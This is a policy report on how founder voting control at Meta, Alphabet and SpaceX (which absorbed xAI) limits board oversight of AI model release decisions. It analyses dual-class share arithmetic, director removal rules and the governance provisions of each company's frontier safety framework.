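# Founder voting control and board oversight of AI safety decisions at Meta, xAI and Alphabet

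## Boards, shareholder votes and frontier safety frameworks

Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX build some of the world's most capable AI models, and at all three the founders hold enough votes to choose the board of directors, which oversees management. Suppose safety staff at such a company tell the board that a new model is too risky to release, but the chief executive wants to release it anyway. The directors vote to hold it back, as company law generally allows. But the chief executive is also the founder and controls most of the votes that elect directors, and so can replace the directors who objected with others who will approve the release.

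How much the directors' vote matters in that situation depends on two sets of rules that developed separately. Company law determines who sits on the board, what the board may decide and who can remove its members. Frontier safety frameworks, which AI developers have published since 2023, set out how a developer assesses severe risks from its most capable models and who inside the company decides how to respond. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over frontier AI, describes a field with no central authority, in which laboratories, large investors and others each have a form of control that the rest lack. In a founder-controlled company, one person may have several of these forms of control.

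### The three companies

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and develops AI models. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, is both chief executive and chair of the board. Alphabet is the parent company of Google and of Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave up their executive posts in 2019 but kept their board seats and their votes. The example above fits Alphabet less well because its founders can elect the board but neither is chief executive.

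SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, became an AI developer by acquiring xAI, which Musk founded in 2023 and which makes the Grok chatbot. xAI had acquired X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX's acquisition of xAI took effect on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before selling shares to the public. China Daily's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026) reported that Musk announced in May that xAI would stop operating as a separate company and become "SpaceXAI". By July, xAI no longer existed as a legal entity and SpaceX had completed its share sale, according to dev.ua's *Elon Musk liquidated xAI and created SpaceXAI* (2026).

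In this report, "xAI" refers to the developer before the merger and appears in references to documents that carry that name, while "SpaceXAI" refers to the AI business inside SpaceX. SpaceX's board is now the relevant board for Grok. Musk chairs it and is also SpaceX's chief executive and chief technical officer.

### What a board does and who elects it

Shareholders provide a corporation's capital, but only the board has authority over the business, according to a law-school text on Open Casebook. The model for this rule is Delaware, where a large share of American public companies are incorporated. Under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board manages the business or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's charter (its founding document) provides otherwise. Every other state has an equivalent rule,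 including Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated.

The board of a large company mostly directs the business, while the chief executive and other officers run it from day to day. Board members tend to be part-timers who meet several times a year. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* lists long-term plans and strategy and the hiring and firing of executive officers among the board's tasks. A safety decision, meaning a decision to train, release, restrict, delay or withdraw a model because of the risk it poses, would normally start with management. The board can take it over, but somebody has to bring it to the board first. Management and the board also overlap, since a chief executive usually sits on the board and may chair it, as Zuckerberg and Musk do.

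Boards do much of their work through committees, small groups of directors who oversee areas such as the accounts or executive pay. A Delaware board can delegate nearly all of its power over the business to a committee, which can consist of a single director. For companies founded since mid-1996, the main exceptions are changes to the bylaws (the company's internal rules) and matters on which the statute requires a shareholder vote, such as most mergers. Releasing an AI model falls under neither exception, so a board could give a safety committee full authority over releases. The board could generally revoke that authority with a later resolution.

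Shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting. The default in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* is a plurality, which means that whoever gets the most votes wins, however few. Candidates rarely face an opponent, so a single vote can be enough to win, as Open Casebook points out, and most large companies have adopted some form of majority rule instead.

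Shareholders can also remove directors before their terms end. In Delaware, the holders of a majority of the votes can remove one director or the entire board without giving a reason. But if the board is staggered, with members coming up for election in different years, shareholders need cause unless the charter waives that requirement. If a particular class of shares elects certain directors, removing them without cause takes a vote of that class. How quickly shareholders can act varies by company. Unless the charter rules it out, the holders of enough votes can act by written consent without a meeting, and a controller can remove directors this way. The board, or anyone the charter or bylaws authorise, can also call a special meeting of shareholders. A dissatisfied majority has to wait for the annual meeting only if neither route is open.

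### Shares, votes and control

The Congressional Research Service's *Dual Class Stock* (2021) reports that about three-quarters of listed American firms give every share one vote. A dual-class company has two kinds of common stock, one with more votes per share than the other. Delaware law allows this if the company's charter provides for it, and every majority the statute requires is then counted in votes rather than shares. The super-voting shares, usually called Class B, tend to stay with founders, managers and early investors, while the public buys Class A. The most common ratio is ten votes to one, which Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX all use.

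In an example from the OECD, a company has 100 shares with ten votes each and 900 with one vote each. The holders of the 100 shares own 10% of the equity but cast 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, about 53%. More generally, if each super-voting share carries *k* votes and the holders own no other shares, they have a majority once they own more than 1/(*k* + 1) of all shares. With ten votes per share, they can outvote all other shareholders if they own more than one-eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1%.

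The New York Stock Exchange largely refused to list companies with dual-class shares from 1940 until 1986. The companies that used them were mainly in media, and some argued that they needed to protect their journalism. Google's 2004 listing brought the practice to technology companies, according to *Supervoters and Stocks*, an investor guide from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers.

A person or group with more than half of the votes that elect directors has voting control, and company lawyers call that person or group the controller. Stock exchanges classify a company with such a majority voter as a controlled company and let it opt out of some of their rules on independent directors. SpaceX told investors that it would be a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules and intended to use the exemptions.

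Independent directors are those without a disqualifying job, business or family tie to the company. Exchanges and courts apply their own tests, so a director may pass one and fail another, but being elected by a controlling shareholder's votes is not disqualifying by itself. A controlling shareholder can therefore elect and remove the whole board even if every director is independent. Independence removes some reasons for siding with the founder, such as a salary, a contract or a family connection, but directors who want to keep their seats still have a reason to side with the founder.

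### How a safety decision moves through a framework

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023, and the first developer adopted one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish their own, and four more joined later. Twelve of these companies, including Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI, had published frameworks by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

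In most of the frameworks, the developer names capability thresholds in advance, such as the point at which a model would give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and promises to add safeguards if a model reaches one. It tests its models against these thresholds, typically during training and before release. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Others limit what users can get the model to do. If the safeguards fall short, the developer may have to halt the model's release or development. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight.

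Frontier safety frameworks began as voluntary commitments. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. The framework must describe the company's internal governance practices but need not give the board any particular role. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories assign oversight of systemic risk to the board in its supervisory function or to another suitable independent body.

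Someone still has to judge whether a test result means a model has crossed a threshold, and whether the safeguards are good enough. Developers usually divide that judgement among several people. An evaluation team runs the tests and writes up the results. An internal reviewer, such as a designated officer or a group of senior staff, examines the evidence and recommends a course of action. An executive then decides, and the board is involved only after that, if at all.

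Developers other than Meta, xAI and Alphabet differ considerably in how they make final decisions. At Amazon, the evaluation team reports a crossed threshold to the head of model development, the chief security officer and the lawyers, and senior leadership decides whether to go ahead. The chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer, has delegated the final decision to the chief scientist. At Naver, in South Korea, a working group selects which risks to raise, and the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. G42, in the United Arab Emirates, has a "Frontier AI Governance Board", which is a group of four company managers rather than a board of directors.

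Naver's arrangement is unusual. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared twelve developers and found that only three had oversight by a board-level risk committee. In most cases, the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether a model went ahead, with too little challenge from the board.

### Being told, overruling, and hiring and firing

Companies often use "oversight" for all of a board's involvement, though the powers it covers vary greatly in strength. One is the right to information. At Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, a staff member is assigned to report to the board every quarter on how the company is carrying out its framework and how its models score on the relevant tests. Directors who receive such reports can ask questions and object, and they cannot easily claim afterwards that they did not know, but the right to information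 does not let them stop a release. They also depend on whoever writes the report. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them, although the State of Delaware adds that they should examine such information critically. In the example at the start, safety staff spoke to the board directly. If their warning had gone through the chief executive, the directors might have heard a milder version, or heard it after the release.

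Boards already have a general power to overrule management, replacing its decision with their own, because management works under their direction. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a majority of the directors at a valid meeting could order a halt to a release even if the safety framework never mentioned the board. A board reversal right is a more specific, written power for the board or a committee to overturn management's safety decision, as OpenAI's framework provides. It may add little to the board's legal authority, but it can give the board an occasion to use that authority, provided that someone also has a duty to bring the decision to the directors in time. Without such a procedure, a release can go ahead without the board ever having considered it.

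A board that can credibly dismiss its chief executive will seldom need to overrule one, since an executive who expects dismissal has good reason to give way earlier. Directors have the same reason to give way to a shareholder who can dismiss them. In a company with widely held shares, the board supervises the chief executive and answers to many shareholders, but when the founder is both chief executive and controlling shareholder, the board answers to the person it supervises.

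SpaceX has removed even its directors' formal power to dismiss Musk. Fortune (2026) reported that only a vote of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, as chair or from the board, and Musk controls that vote. Overseers of investment funds complained in a letter that he could lose the posts only by voting against himself. At a company with the usual rules, the board could at least dismiss a founder as chief executive before the founder could respond as a shareholder.

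A controlling shareholder can elect directors, but this power does not include a vote on whether to release a model or a general right to cancel a board resolution. If the board resolves to block a release, the resolution stands until the controller persuades the directors to reverse it, or changes the board and the new board reverses it. A chief executive who released the model before then would be defying the board.

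## How founders control the votes at Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

A controlling founder's ability to undo a board's safety decision depends on how many votes he has and how quickly he can replace the board. Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, and Musk has a majority at SpaceX. Page and Brin have a majority at Alphabet only if they vote together. How long it would take to install a new board depends on each company's charter and bylaws. Alphabet's shareholders can act only at a meeting, unlike those at Meta and SpaceX.

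### How a small holding becomes a majority

Take a company with *N* voting shares. A fraction *f* of them are super-voting shares with *k* votes each, and the others have one vote each. The super-voting shares carry *kfN* votes and the others carry (1 − *f*)*N*. Since *N* cancels out, the super-voting shares' part of the total vote is

*kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*).

This is more than half when *kf* is larger than 1 − *f*, that is, when *f* is larger than 1/(*k* + 1). The threshold is one-eleventh, or 9.1%, with ten votes per share, as given earlier, and would be 4.8% with twenty.

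In 2026 Alphabet has 835.8 million Class B shares with ten votes each. They carry 8.358 billion of the company's 14.18 billion votes, or 58.9%. The other 5.82 billion votes come from Class A shares, which have one vote each, so Class B makes up about 12.55% of the voting shares. With *f* = 0.1255 and *k* = 10, the formula also gives 58.9%.

Alphabet also has Class C shares, which carry no votes. They reduce the stake a founder needs for control, because they add equity without adding votes. If a fraction *c* of all shares has no vote, the holders of super-voting shares need only (1 − *c*)/(*k* + 1) of the company. Class C makes up roughly 45% of Alphabet's shares, which lowers the threshold from 9.1% to about 5%.

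The Class C shares also slow the dilution of the founders' votes. Technology companies pay staff partly in new shares, and each new voting share slightly reduces the founders' percentage of the vote. According to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), the board asked shareholders to add 200 million Class C shares to the stock plan. Issuing these shares does not change Page's and Brin's combined percentage of the vote, whereas issuing the same number of Class A shares would have cut it from about 52.7% to 52.0%. SpaceX could do the same, since its charter authorises 10 billion non-voting shares, none of which it had issued when it went public.

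### Who holds the votes

Meta describes Zuckerberg as its "largest and controlling shareholder" in its *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document a listed company sends to shareholders before a vote. Published estimates put his share of the votes at 58% to 61%. If he owned all the Class B shares and no other voting shares, he would hold 12.1% to 13.5% of Meta's voting shares. He could then sell a quarter to a third of his holding before losing his majority of the votes. He has been chief executive since 2004 and chair since 2012.

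At Alphabet, Page has a little over a quarter of the votes and Brin has about a quarter. Neither can elect a director if all other shareholders are opposed. If they disagreed, the holders of the other 47% would decide the outcome. Their joint majority is also smaller than Zuckerberg's. A Class B share turns into a Class A share when its owner sells it, so for each share the founders sell, they lose ten votes and the total falls by nine. By that arithmetic, Page and Brin would drop to half of the votes after selling about 70 million of their roughly 747 million Class B shares. Sales by other Class B holders increase the founders' share of the votes, because they reduce the total but not the number the founders hold.

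Sundar Pichai is Alphabet's chief executive, and John Hennessy chairs its board. If the directors overruled Pichai on a safety decision, he could not replace them on his own. He would need the support of both founders, or of one founder and many outside shareholders.

Figures for Musk's voting power at SpaceX differ depending on which shares they include. The highest, 85.1%, appears in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which repeats it from the May filing. That figure is from before the share sale and includes 350 million Class B shares that Musk had options to buy but had not bought. Counted the same way, his share of the votes after the sale would be 84.4%. Without the unexercised options, it would be 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks managing the sale used their right to buy extra shares.

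The banks bought all of those extra shares, and trading began on 12 June 2026, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Musk's share of the votes at listing was therefore 82.3%. Reuters' *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026) reported in August that he had held more than 82% of the votes since the listing. A merger with Tesla might have changed that share, but Betz's *Tesla, SpaceX end talks to combine companies over core disagreement* (2026) reported in December that the two companies had ended their talks when committees of their boards could not agree on a valuation.

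In April, The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) gave a lower figure, 79% of the votes on about 42% of the equity. This is probably because it excludes 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares that Musk received in January and March 2026 but has yet to earn. Excluding them from the pre-sale share counts in SpaceX's June filing gives 78.8% of the votes and 42.5% of the equity. Some reports give 83.8% of the votes, which is within the range these counting methods produce.

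The restricted shares matter for control because Musk can already vote them. He keeps one billion of them only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values, the highest being $7.5 trillion, and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The other 302 million replaced an xAI award that would have paid out in Class A shares, which carry one vote each, instead of Class B shares, which carry ten. He keeps these only if SpaceX meets market value targets and builds data centres beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. Together the restricted shares carry about 13 billion votes, a fifth of the total. Without them, Musk would still have about 78% of the votes.

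Musk controlled xAI, the developer of Grok, before SpaceX bought it. He was its chief executive and a director from March 2023, and also its president and treasurer after it merged with X in 2025. SpaceX's accounts treat SpaceX, xAI and X as having been under common control when they merged. As a private company, xAI did not have to follow a stock exchange's rules on independent directors. It began as a Nevada public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. News reports in 2025 revealed that it had given up this status in 2024.

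### Independent directors at controlled companies

Nasdaq's rules do not require a controlled company to have a majority of independent directors. They also allow directors who are not independent to choose board candidates and set executives' pay.

SpaceX uses part of this freedom. Its board classed five of its eight directors as independent, which meets the ordinary rule's requirement for a majority. But Antonio Gracias, who is not one of those five, sits on the committee that recommends board candidates and oversees pay. Gracias runs the investment firm Valor, has sat on SpaceX's board since 2010 and was previously a director of Tesla. Valor's funds held about 6.7% of SpaceX's Class A shares after the offering, and Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX had pledged part of the proceeds to repay debt held by Valor and others.

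Meta also has a majority voter, but only independent directors sit on its equivalent committee. Of the twelve board candidates Meta put forward in 2026, all except Zuckerberg were independent. The committee's chair, Peggy Alford, was chief financial officer of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, from 2017 to 2019. A past job like this does not prevent a director from counting as independent today.

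Alphabet would be a controlled company only if Page and Brin acted together as a group. Either way, it would meet the ordinary independence requirements, since seven of its ten directors are independent and only independent directors sit on its four main committees.

All three boards have independent majorities, but a founder with enough votes could replace the independent directors with equally independent people who already agree that a model should be released.

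### From a disputed decision to a new board

Meta and Alphabet are incorporated in Delaware, and neither put a move to another state on the agenda of its 2026 annual meeting. SpaceX moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024. The important rules for replacing directors come mostly from each company's charter and bylaws.

| | Meta | Alphabet | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | All directors, every year | All directors, every year | All directors, every year; Class B alone elects a majority |
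| Removal without cause | Yes* | Yes | Yes |
| Written consent without a meeting | Yes* | No | Yes |
| Who fills vacancies | Shareholders or the board* | The board | Shareholders or remaining directors; for Class B seats, only Class B holders or the directors they elected |
| Date on which super-voting rights end | None | None | None |

\* As long as Class B shares carry a majority of Meta's votes.

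Suppose that Meta's twelve directors vote seven to five to hold back a model. Zuckerberg could reverse the decision by replacing only two of the seven with directors who favour release. By signing a written consent, he can remove the two without giving a reason and fill their seats. The new board could then meet and vote to release the model.

Federal securities rules slow this down somewhat. A listed company must generally send its shareholders an information statement at least 20 days before an action by written consent takes effect. Until then, the seven directors remain in office and their resolution stands. That leaves time for further tests on a model or for a director to resign publicly, but a determined founder would probably wait out the delay.

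Meta's charter gives directors more protection once Class B shares carry less than half of the votes. The board then divides into three groups with staggered three-year terms, and the board alone fills vacancies. Shareholders can remove directors only for cause and can no longer act by written consent. These provisions would make it much harder for an outside investor to take over the board after Zuckerberg loses his majority, but they don't protect directors against Zuckerberg while he still has it.

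Page and Brin would have a slower route even if they agreed from the start. Alphabet's shareholders cannot act by written consent, so the founders would need a meeting. Alphabet held its last annual meeting on 5 June 2026. A dispute that began a month later could run for eleven months unless someone called a special meeting, which requires at least ten days' notice under Delaware law. The founders are neither chair nor chief executive, the posts that often carry the right to call one.

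At the meeting itself, their votes would be enough. Alphabet elects directors by majority vote and allows shareholders to remove them with or without cause. The board fills vacant seats, and Page and Brin are both directors. If they removed the other eight, the two of them would be the remaining board and could appoint the successors. They could also vote for their own candidates at an annual election, provided they had nominated them in time.

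At SpaceX, Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five of the eight: Musk, Gracias, SpaceX's president Gwynne Shotwell, the investor Luke Nosek and the Google executive Donald Harrison. Class A and Class B holders together elect the other three. Musk has about 91.6% of the Class B votes and 82.3% of the combined votes, so he decides both elections.

Acting alone, Musk can therefore remove any SpaceX director and name the replacement by written consent. The charter doesn't require a meeting or prior notice to other shareholders, though the federal 20-day rule would still apply. Musk can also call a special meeting as chair, chief executive or founder. SpaceX's bylaws exempt Musk from the notice requirements that other shareholders must meet to nominate directors or raise other business. Directors could not dilute Musk's influence by enlarging the board, because the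 51% rule would apply to the larger board. On a board of ten, for example, Class B would elect six directors.

The special class vote could also keep Musk in control of the board even if he lost his majority of the overall vote. Suppose he sold every share except the 1.3 billion restricted ones, and other Class B holders kept theirs. He would then own about a tenth of the company and have about 45% of all votes. Because the Class B shares he sold would have turned into Class A, he would still hold 73% of the remaining Class B, enough to elect and remove five of the eight directors. Neither Meta nor Alphabet gives its founders a comparable right, so they could no longer be certain of choosing the board if they lost their overall majority.

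Outside shareholders can do little to challenge Musk's control of SpaceX. To put an ordinary proposal to a vote, they must hold shares worth at least $1 million, or 3% of the voting shares, for six months. They must also solicit support from holders of at least 67% of the votes eligible to be cast on it. These conditions do not apply to board nominations, but a rival candidate would need Musk's votes to win. The bylaws also restrict shareholders' lawsuits.

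### How long the super-voting rights last

A sunset clause would end the founders' extra votes after a set period. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII), an association of pension funds and other large investors, wants companies to move to one vote per share within seven years of listing unless the holders of each class vote to extend the arrangement. CII (2026) complained to SpaceX that its Class B shares have no time limit and lose their extra votes only on transfer. Under a seven-year rule, the extra votes would have expired in 2011 at Google and 2019 at Facebook, and would expire in 2033 at SpaceX. None of the three companies has such a rule. At Meta's 2026 meeting, a shareholder proposal challenged the dual-class structure. The board recommended voting against it, arguing that the structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term.

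Exceptions weaken the limit that conversion on transfer places on founder control. At SpaceX they cover transfers to family members, to certain trusts and for some kinds of estate planning, so Musk's heirs could inherit shares that still have ten votes each. SpaceX can also issue new Class B shares, though only to Musk, his family and entities that the charter permits. A board could therefore wait a very long time for a founder's control to end.

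### Whether the board can dismiss the founder

Directors whom a founder can vote out may still be able to dismiss the founder as chief executive. Meta says its executive officers serve at the board's discretion. The directors could therefore dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive after a dispute over an AI model and appoint someone who would carry out their decision. Zuckerberg would remain the controlling shareholder and could elect a board that would reappoint him. Until then, his replacement would run the company, which would give the board more practical control than a resolution alone.

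Pichai does not have the votes to stop Alphabet's board from dismissing him. The founders could reverse a dismissal only through a shareholders' meeting, which would be slower, and they would have to agree that keeping him was worth the effort.

SpaceX's charter leaves Musk's removal to the Class B holders. Harvard Law School professor Lucian Bebchuk called the provision "not common" in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, since boards usually keep the formal authority to remove a chief executive.

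As SpaceX describes it, the clause mentions the posts of chief executive and chair but not Musk's third post, chief technical officer. The board could apparently take that title away, though Musk would still be in charge of the engineers as chief executive.

The clause protects the positions Musk holds but not his individual decisions, which is a more useful gap. SpaceX's directors can still overrule him on the release of a Grok model, or set up a committee to decide on releases. With all eight directors voting, either step would need five votes against him. The three directors elected by all shareholders would need support from at least two of the four directors besides Musk whom Class B shareholders elect, and Musk can remove any of these seven.

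## What the three companies' safety frameworks say about the board

The directors of Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX can stop the release of a model, at least until a founder replaces them, but only if they learn of the decision in time. A frontier safety framework is the natural place to require that such decisions go to the board, but the governance provisions in the three companies' frameworks contain no such requirement. Meta's provisions mention its board in one sentence, about compliance, and Google's and xAI's do not mention a board.

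Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* reached its second version in April 2026. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers the Gemini models, followed ten days later and was still the latest version in late July, according to Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework*. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which covers Grok, took effect on 30 June. SpaceX already owned xAI by then, but the framework does not mention SpaceX by name. It presumably now belongs to SpaceX's AI business.

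The table compares the governance provisions of the three frameworks on five questions.

| | Meta, April 2026 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on release? | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk; a second passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | Not stated |
| Who may overrule the decision? | Not stated, but the Chief AI Officer supervises the Director | Not stated | Not stated |
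| What does the board hear? | Not stated; the board oversees product and regulatory compliance | Not stated | Not stated |
| What happens in a disagreement? | No procedure between the two officers; a planned channel for staff reports | "Escalation procedures", with no details | No procedure; staff can escalate incidents |
| Who can change the framework? | The Director is responsible for updates, under the Chief AI Officer | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review updates | Not stated |

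### Who approves a release

Meta describes its process in the most detail. Staff first test a model without its safeguards to see how dangerous it would be. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk use the results to assign a risk level, which determines the security measures Meta needs before it can consider a release. Once the safeguards are in place, staff assess the remaining risk. The research or product teams then review that assessment, with help from other disciplines where needed.

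Meta gives two accounts of who must then approve the release. Section 2.1.3 allows the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director to ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. Section 2.3 requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment. The Director's approval alone would therefore be enough under section 2.1.3 but not under section 2.3. Meta may intend the Director to handle routine releases on the Chief AI Officer's behalf, though neither section mentions such an arrangement.

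The opposite case, in which the Director wants to hold a model back and the Chief AI Officer wants to release it, matters more for safety. Under either passage, the Chief AI Officer can release the model. The Director, who is responsible for carrying out Meta's risk assessments, therefore cannot veto a release.

Once a model has reached one of the capability thresholds in Google's framework, Google can release it only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable. The same rule applies to high-risk uses inside the company, such as automating AI research. For the more serious thresholds, the function must also review a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk far enough. The function can also let Google skip the full capability assessment for small, low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

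The governance section of Google's safety framework is three sentences long and does not name an officer, a committee or a board. It describes Google's internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive", states that the company has clearly allocated responsibilities, and mentions "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures to ensure appropriate oversight".

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), a review of its work on responsible AI published in February, says that Google DeepMind has a Launch Review forum that "approves model releases". This forum may well be the governance function in the framework, which came out two months later, but Google does not connect the two. The report also does not explain who sits on the forum or whether Alphabet's chief executive can overrule it.

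xAI's framework contains a test for releases but no one to apply it. The company compares each risk with its criteria for acceptable risk, adds a safety margin, and goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable. The final decision also depends on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". That judgement must belong to somebody, and nothing in the framework prevents it from being Musk's. As SpaceX's chief executive and chief technical officer, he could make the decision himself and still follow the text.

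The three companies also differ on whether these rules apply before release. xAI applies its test to a model's further development as well as its release. Meta commits to having safeguards in place before developing or deploying a model that would contribute substantially to a catastrophe, but the approval step in its governance section applies to deployment. Google requires a certain level of security for a dangerous model's weights while development continues, but it does not require the governance function's approval for further training, so a director who wanted to stop a training run would have no scheduled decision to wait for.

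### Overruling and disagreement

Meta's framework has no procedure for resolving disagreements between its Director of Alignment and Risk and its Chief AI Officer. If the director concludes that a model's safeguards are too weak and the Chief AI Officer disagrees, the ordinary chain of command applies and the Chief AI Officer prevails. If both oppose a release that Zuckerberg wants, section 2.3 still requires the Chief AI Officer's approval, but Zuckerberg, as chief executive, could presumably replace the officer with someone who would give it. A board vote has the same weakness, because he can also replace the directors.

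Meta is still developing an internal channel through which staff will be able to report suspected breaches of its framework or serious dangers to the public. Staff may report anonymously, and Meta promises to protect those who report in good faith from retaliation. All reports go to the Chief AI Officer, the Director and the company's internal governance function. The Chief AI Officer would therefore receive complaints about releases he or she had approved. Only the governance function is outside the Chief AI Officer's chain of command, and the framework does not require it to pass complaints to the board.

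Google's "escalation procedures" might cover such a dispute. An escalation procedure passes a disagreement to someone more senior. At Alphabet it could go as far as the board, the most senior level, but the term would also fit a procedure that ends with a vice-president. xAI lists escalation by employees among the ways it may learn of a critical incident or an imminent threat. That could help if a model is already causing trouble, but it does not settle a dispute over whether to release the model.

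### What reaches the board

Meta's framework mentions the board in only one sentence, which gives it "oversight of the company's product and regulatory compliance". How much this covers depends on what counts as compliance. Since California now requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, Meta's directors could reasonably ask for evidence that management had carried out the tests and obtained the approvals. But management can follow every step and still misjudge how much risk is acceptable in a release, and a compliance check would not detect that mistake.

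None of the three companies' governance provisions include a regular report to the board like the quarterly one at Magic, a coding start-up. Meta's directors could learn about a model from its preparedness report, a public document covering the test results, the safeguards, the remaining risk and the reasons for release. Meta also promises to describe the internal process that recommended the model for deployment. But it commits only to publishing the report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". That wording allows publication on the day of release or later, so a director who relied on the report could read it too late to object.

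Google's framework is more explicit about informing governments than about informing directors. If a model reaches one of the serious thresholds and poses a substantial, unmitigated risk to public safety, Google aims to share relevant information with the authorities, which may include test results and its plans for reducing the risk. The framework does not rule out Alphabet's board learning of such a model after a government does.

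Alphabet's directors can also learn about AI risk through the AGI Futures Council, a group of Google senior managers and Alphabet board members described in Google's progress report. The Council advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities, risks and effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Its advice includes priorities for technical safety and security.

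Directors on the Council can hear about safety problems from the people working on them and raise them with the rest of the board. But the Council only makes recommendations, and it deals with long-term issues rather than upcoming releases. Because managers also sit on it, it is not a board committee, and the directors could not delegate their power over releases to it. Google does not name the directors who take part. If they are Page and Brin, the Council would inform the people who control the board but do little for its independent members.

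### Who can change the frameworks

At Meta, the Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for updating the framework under the supervision of the Chief AI Officer, so the two officers whose decisions it governs are also in charge of revising it. Meta plans to review the framework at least once a year. xAI promises periodic reviews and expects significant changes as its models improve, but does not name anyone who must approve them.

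Google also reviews its framework at least once a year, and "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" then review the new version. The phrase could include Alphabet's board, but Google DeepMind's earlier *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) listed three internal councils as examples of corporate governance bodies: the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council, both at Google DeepMind, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. If the phrase still has that meaning, updates do not need to go to the board.

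Under version 2.0, from February 2025, Google had to draw up a response plan when tests showed that a model was approaching a dangerous level of capability, and one or more of these councils had to review and approve the plan. It could include halting deployment or further development until adequate safeguards were available. The AGI Safety Council also checked periodically whether the company was carrying out the framework.

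Even then it was unclear who had the final say. Google listed the councils as examples, joined by "and/or", so a plan might go to any of them or to some other body. Google DeepMind (2025) said in April that the AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, makes recommendations on safety measures, which sounds more like advice than approval. Still, staff and outsiders knew which groups to ask about a decision.

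Seven months later, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) replaced the names with "appropriate governance function" and had no governance section. It also dropped the passage about response plans that put deployment or development on hold, but it still required an approved safety case before the external release of a model at a dangerous level. Version 3.1 restored a governance section but not the names or that passage.

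xAI's framework has changed more often, and the role of its "risk owners" shows how quickly a check can come and go. These are people to whom the company assigns responsibility for particular risks. Under xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), from August, their only stated duty was to reduce the risks that the company had identified. At the end of December, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) gave them two more duties, watching for critical incidents and carrying out "periodic audits to enforce framework implementation". The June 2026 version kept the monitoring but dropped the audits. It refers instead to "ongoing legal and compliance reviews", without assigning them to anyone. The audit duty had lasted six months.

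An audit by risk owners was a modest check, since they would have been reviewing a system they helped run, and xAI did not require them to report the results to the board. But it would have produced findings that a director could ask to see. The June version also omits xAI's earlier promise that employees could report violations of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation.

xAI removed its published numerical limits in June as well. Both 2025 versions set a maximum rate at which a model could answer restricted questions about biology and chemistry, one in twenty, and required it to be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on a test of honesty called MASK. These limits covered few of the possible dangers, and the second was lenient. But a director without technical training could have compared them with a test result and asked why a model that failed was going ahead.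 Under the June text, the director would have to challenge an overall judgement by an unnamed decision-maker.

The June version is stricter than the 2025 versions in one respect. It commits xAI to going ahead with a release only if the risks are acceptable, whereas the 2025 versions allowed xAI to weigh the release's expected benefits against the risks that a benchmark had revealed. The practical difference depends on who decides what is acceptable.

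### How outside reviewers rate the frameworks

The most detailed outside assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from powerful technologies, collected evidence on nine AI companies up to 3 June. Seven independent experts used this evidence to grade the companies from A to F in six areas, against fixed descriptions rather than relative to each other.

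Two of the areas relate to governance. In the safety frameworks area, the experts considered how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks. Risk governance includes clear responsibility for risks and independent oversight. The governance and accountability area has four indicators, of which one is whether the company's legal structure enforceably puts safety ahead of profit and the other three concern whistleblowing.

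| | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | C | C− |
| Meta | C− | D+ |
| xAI | D | F |

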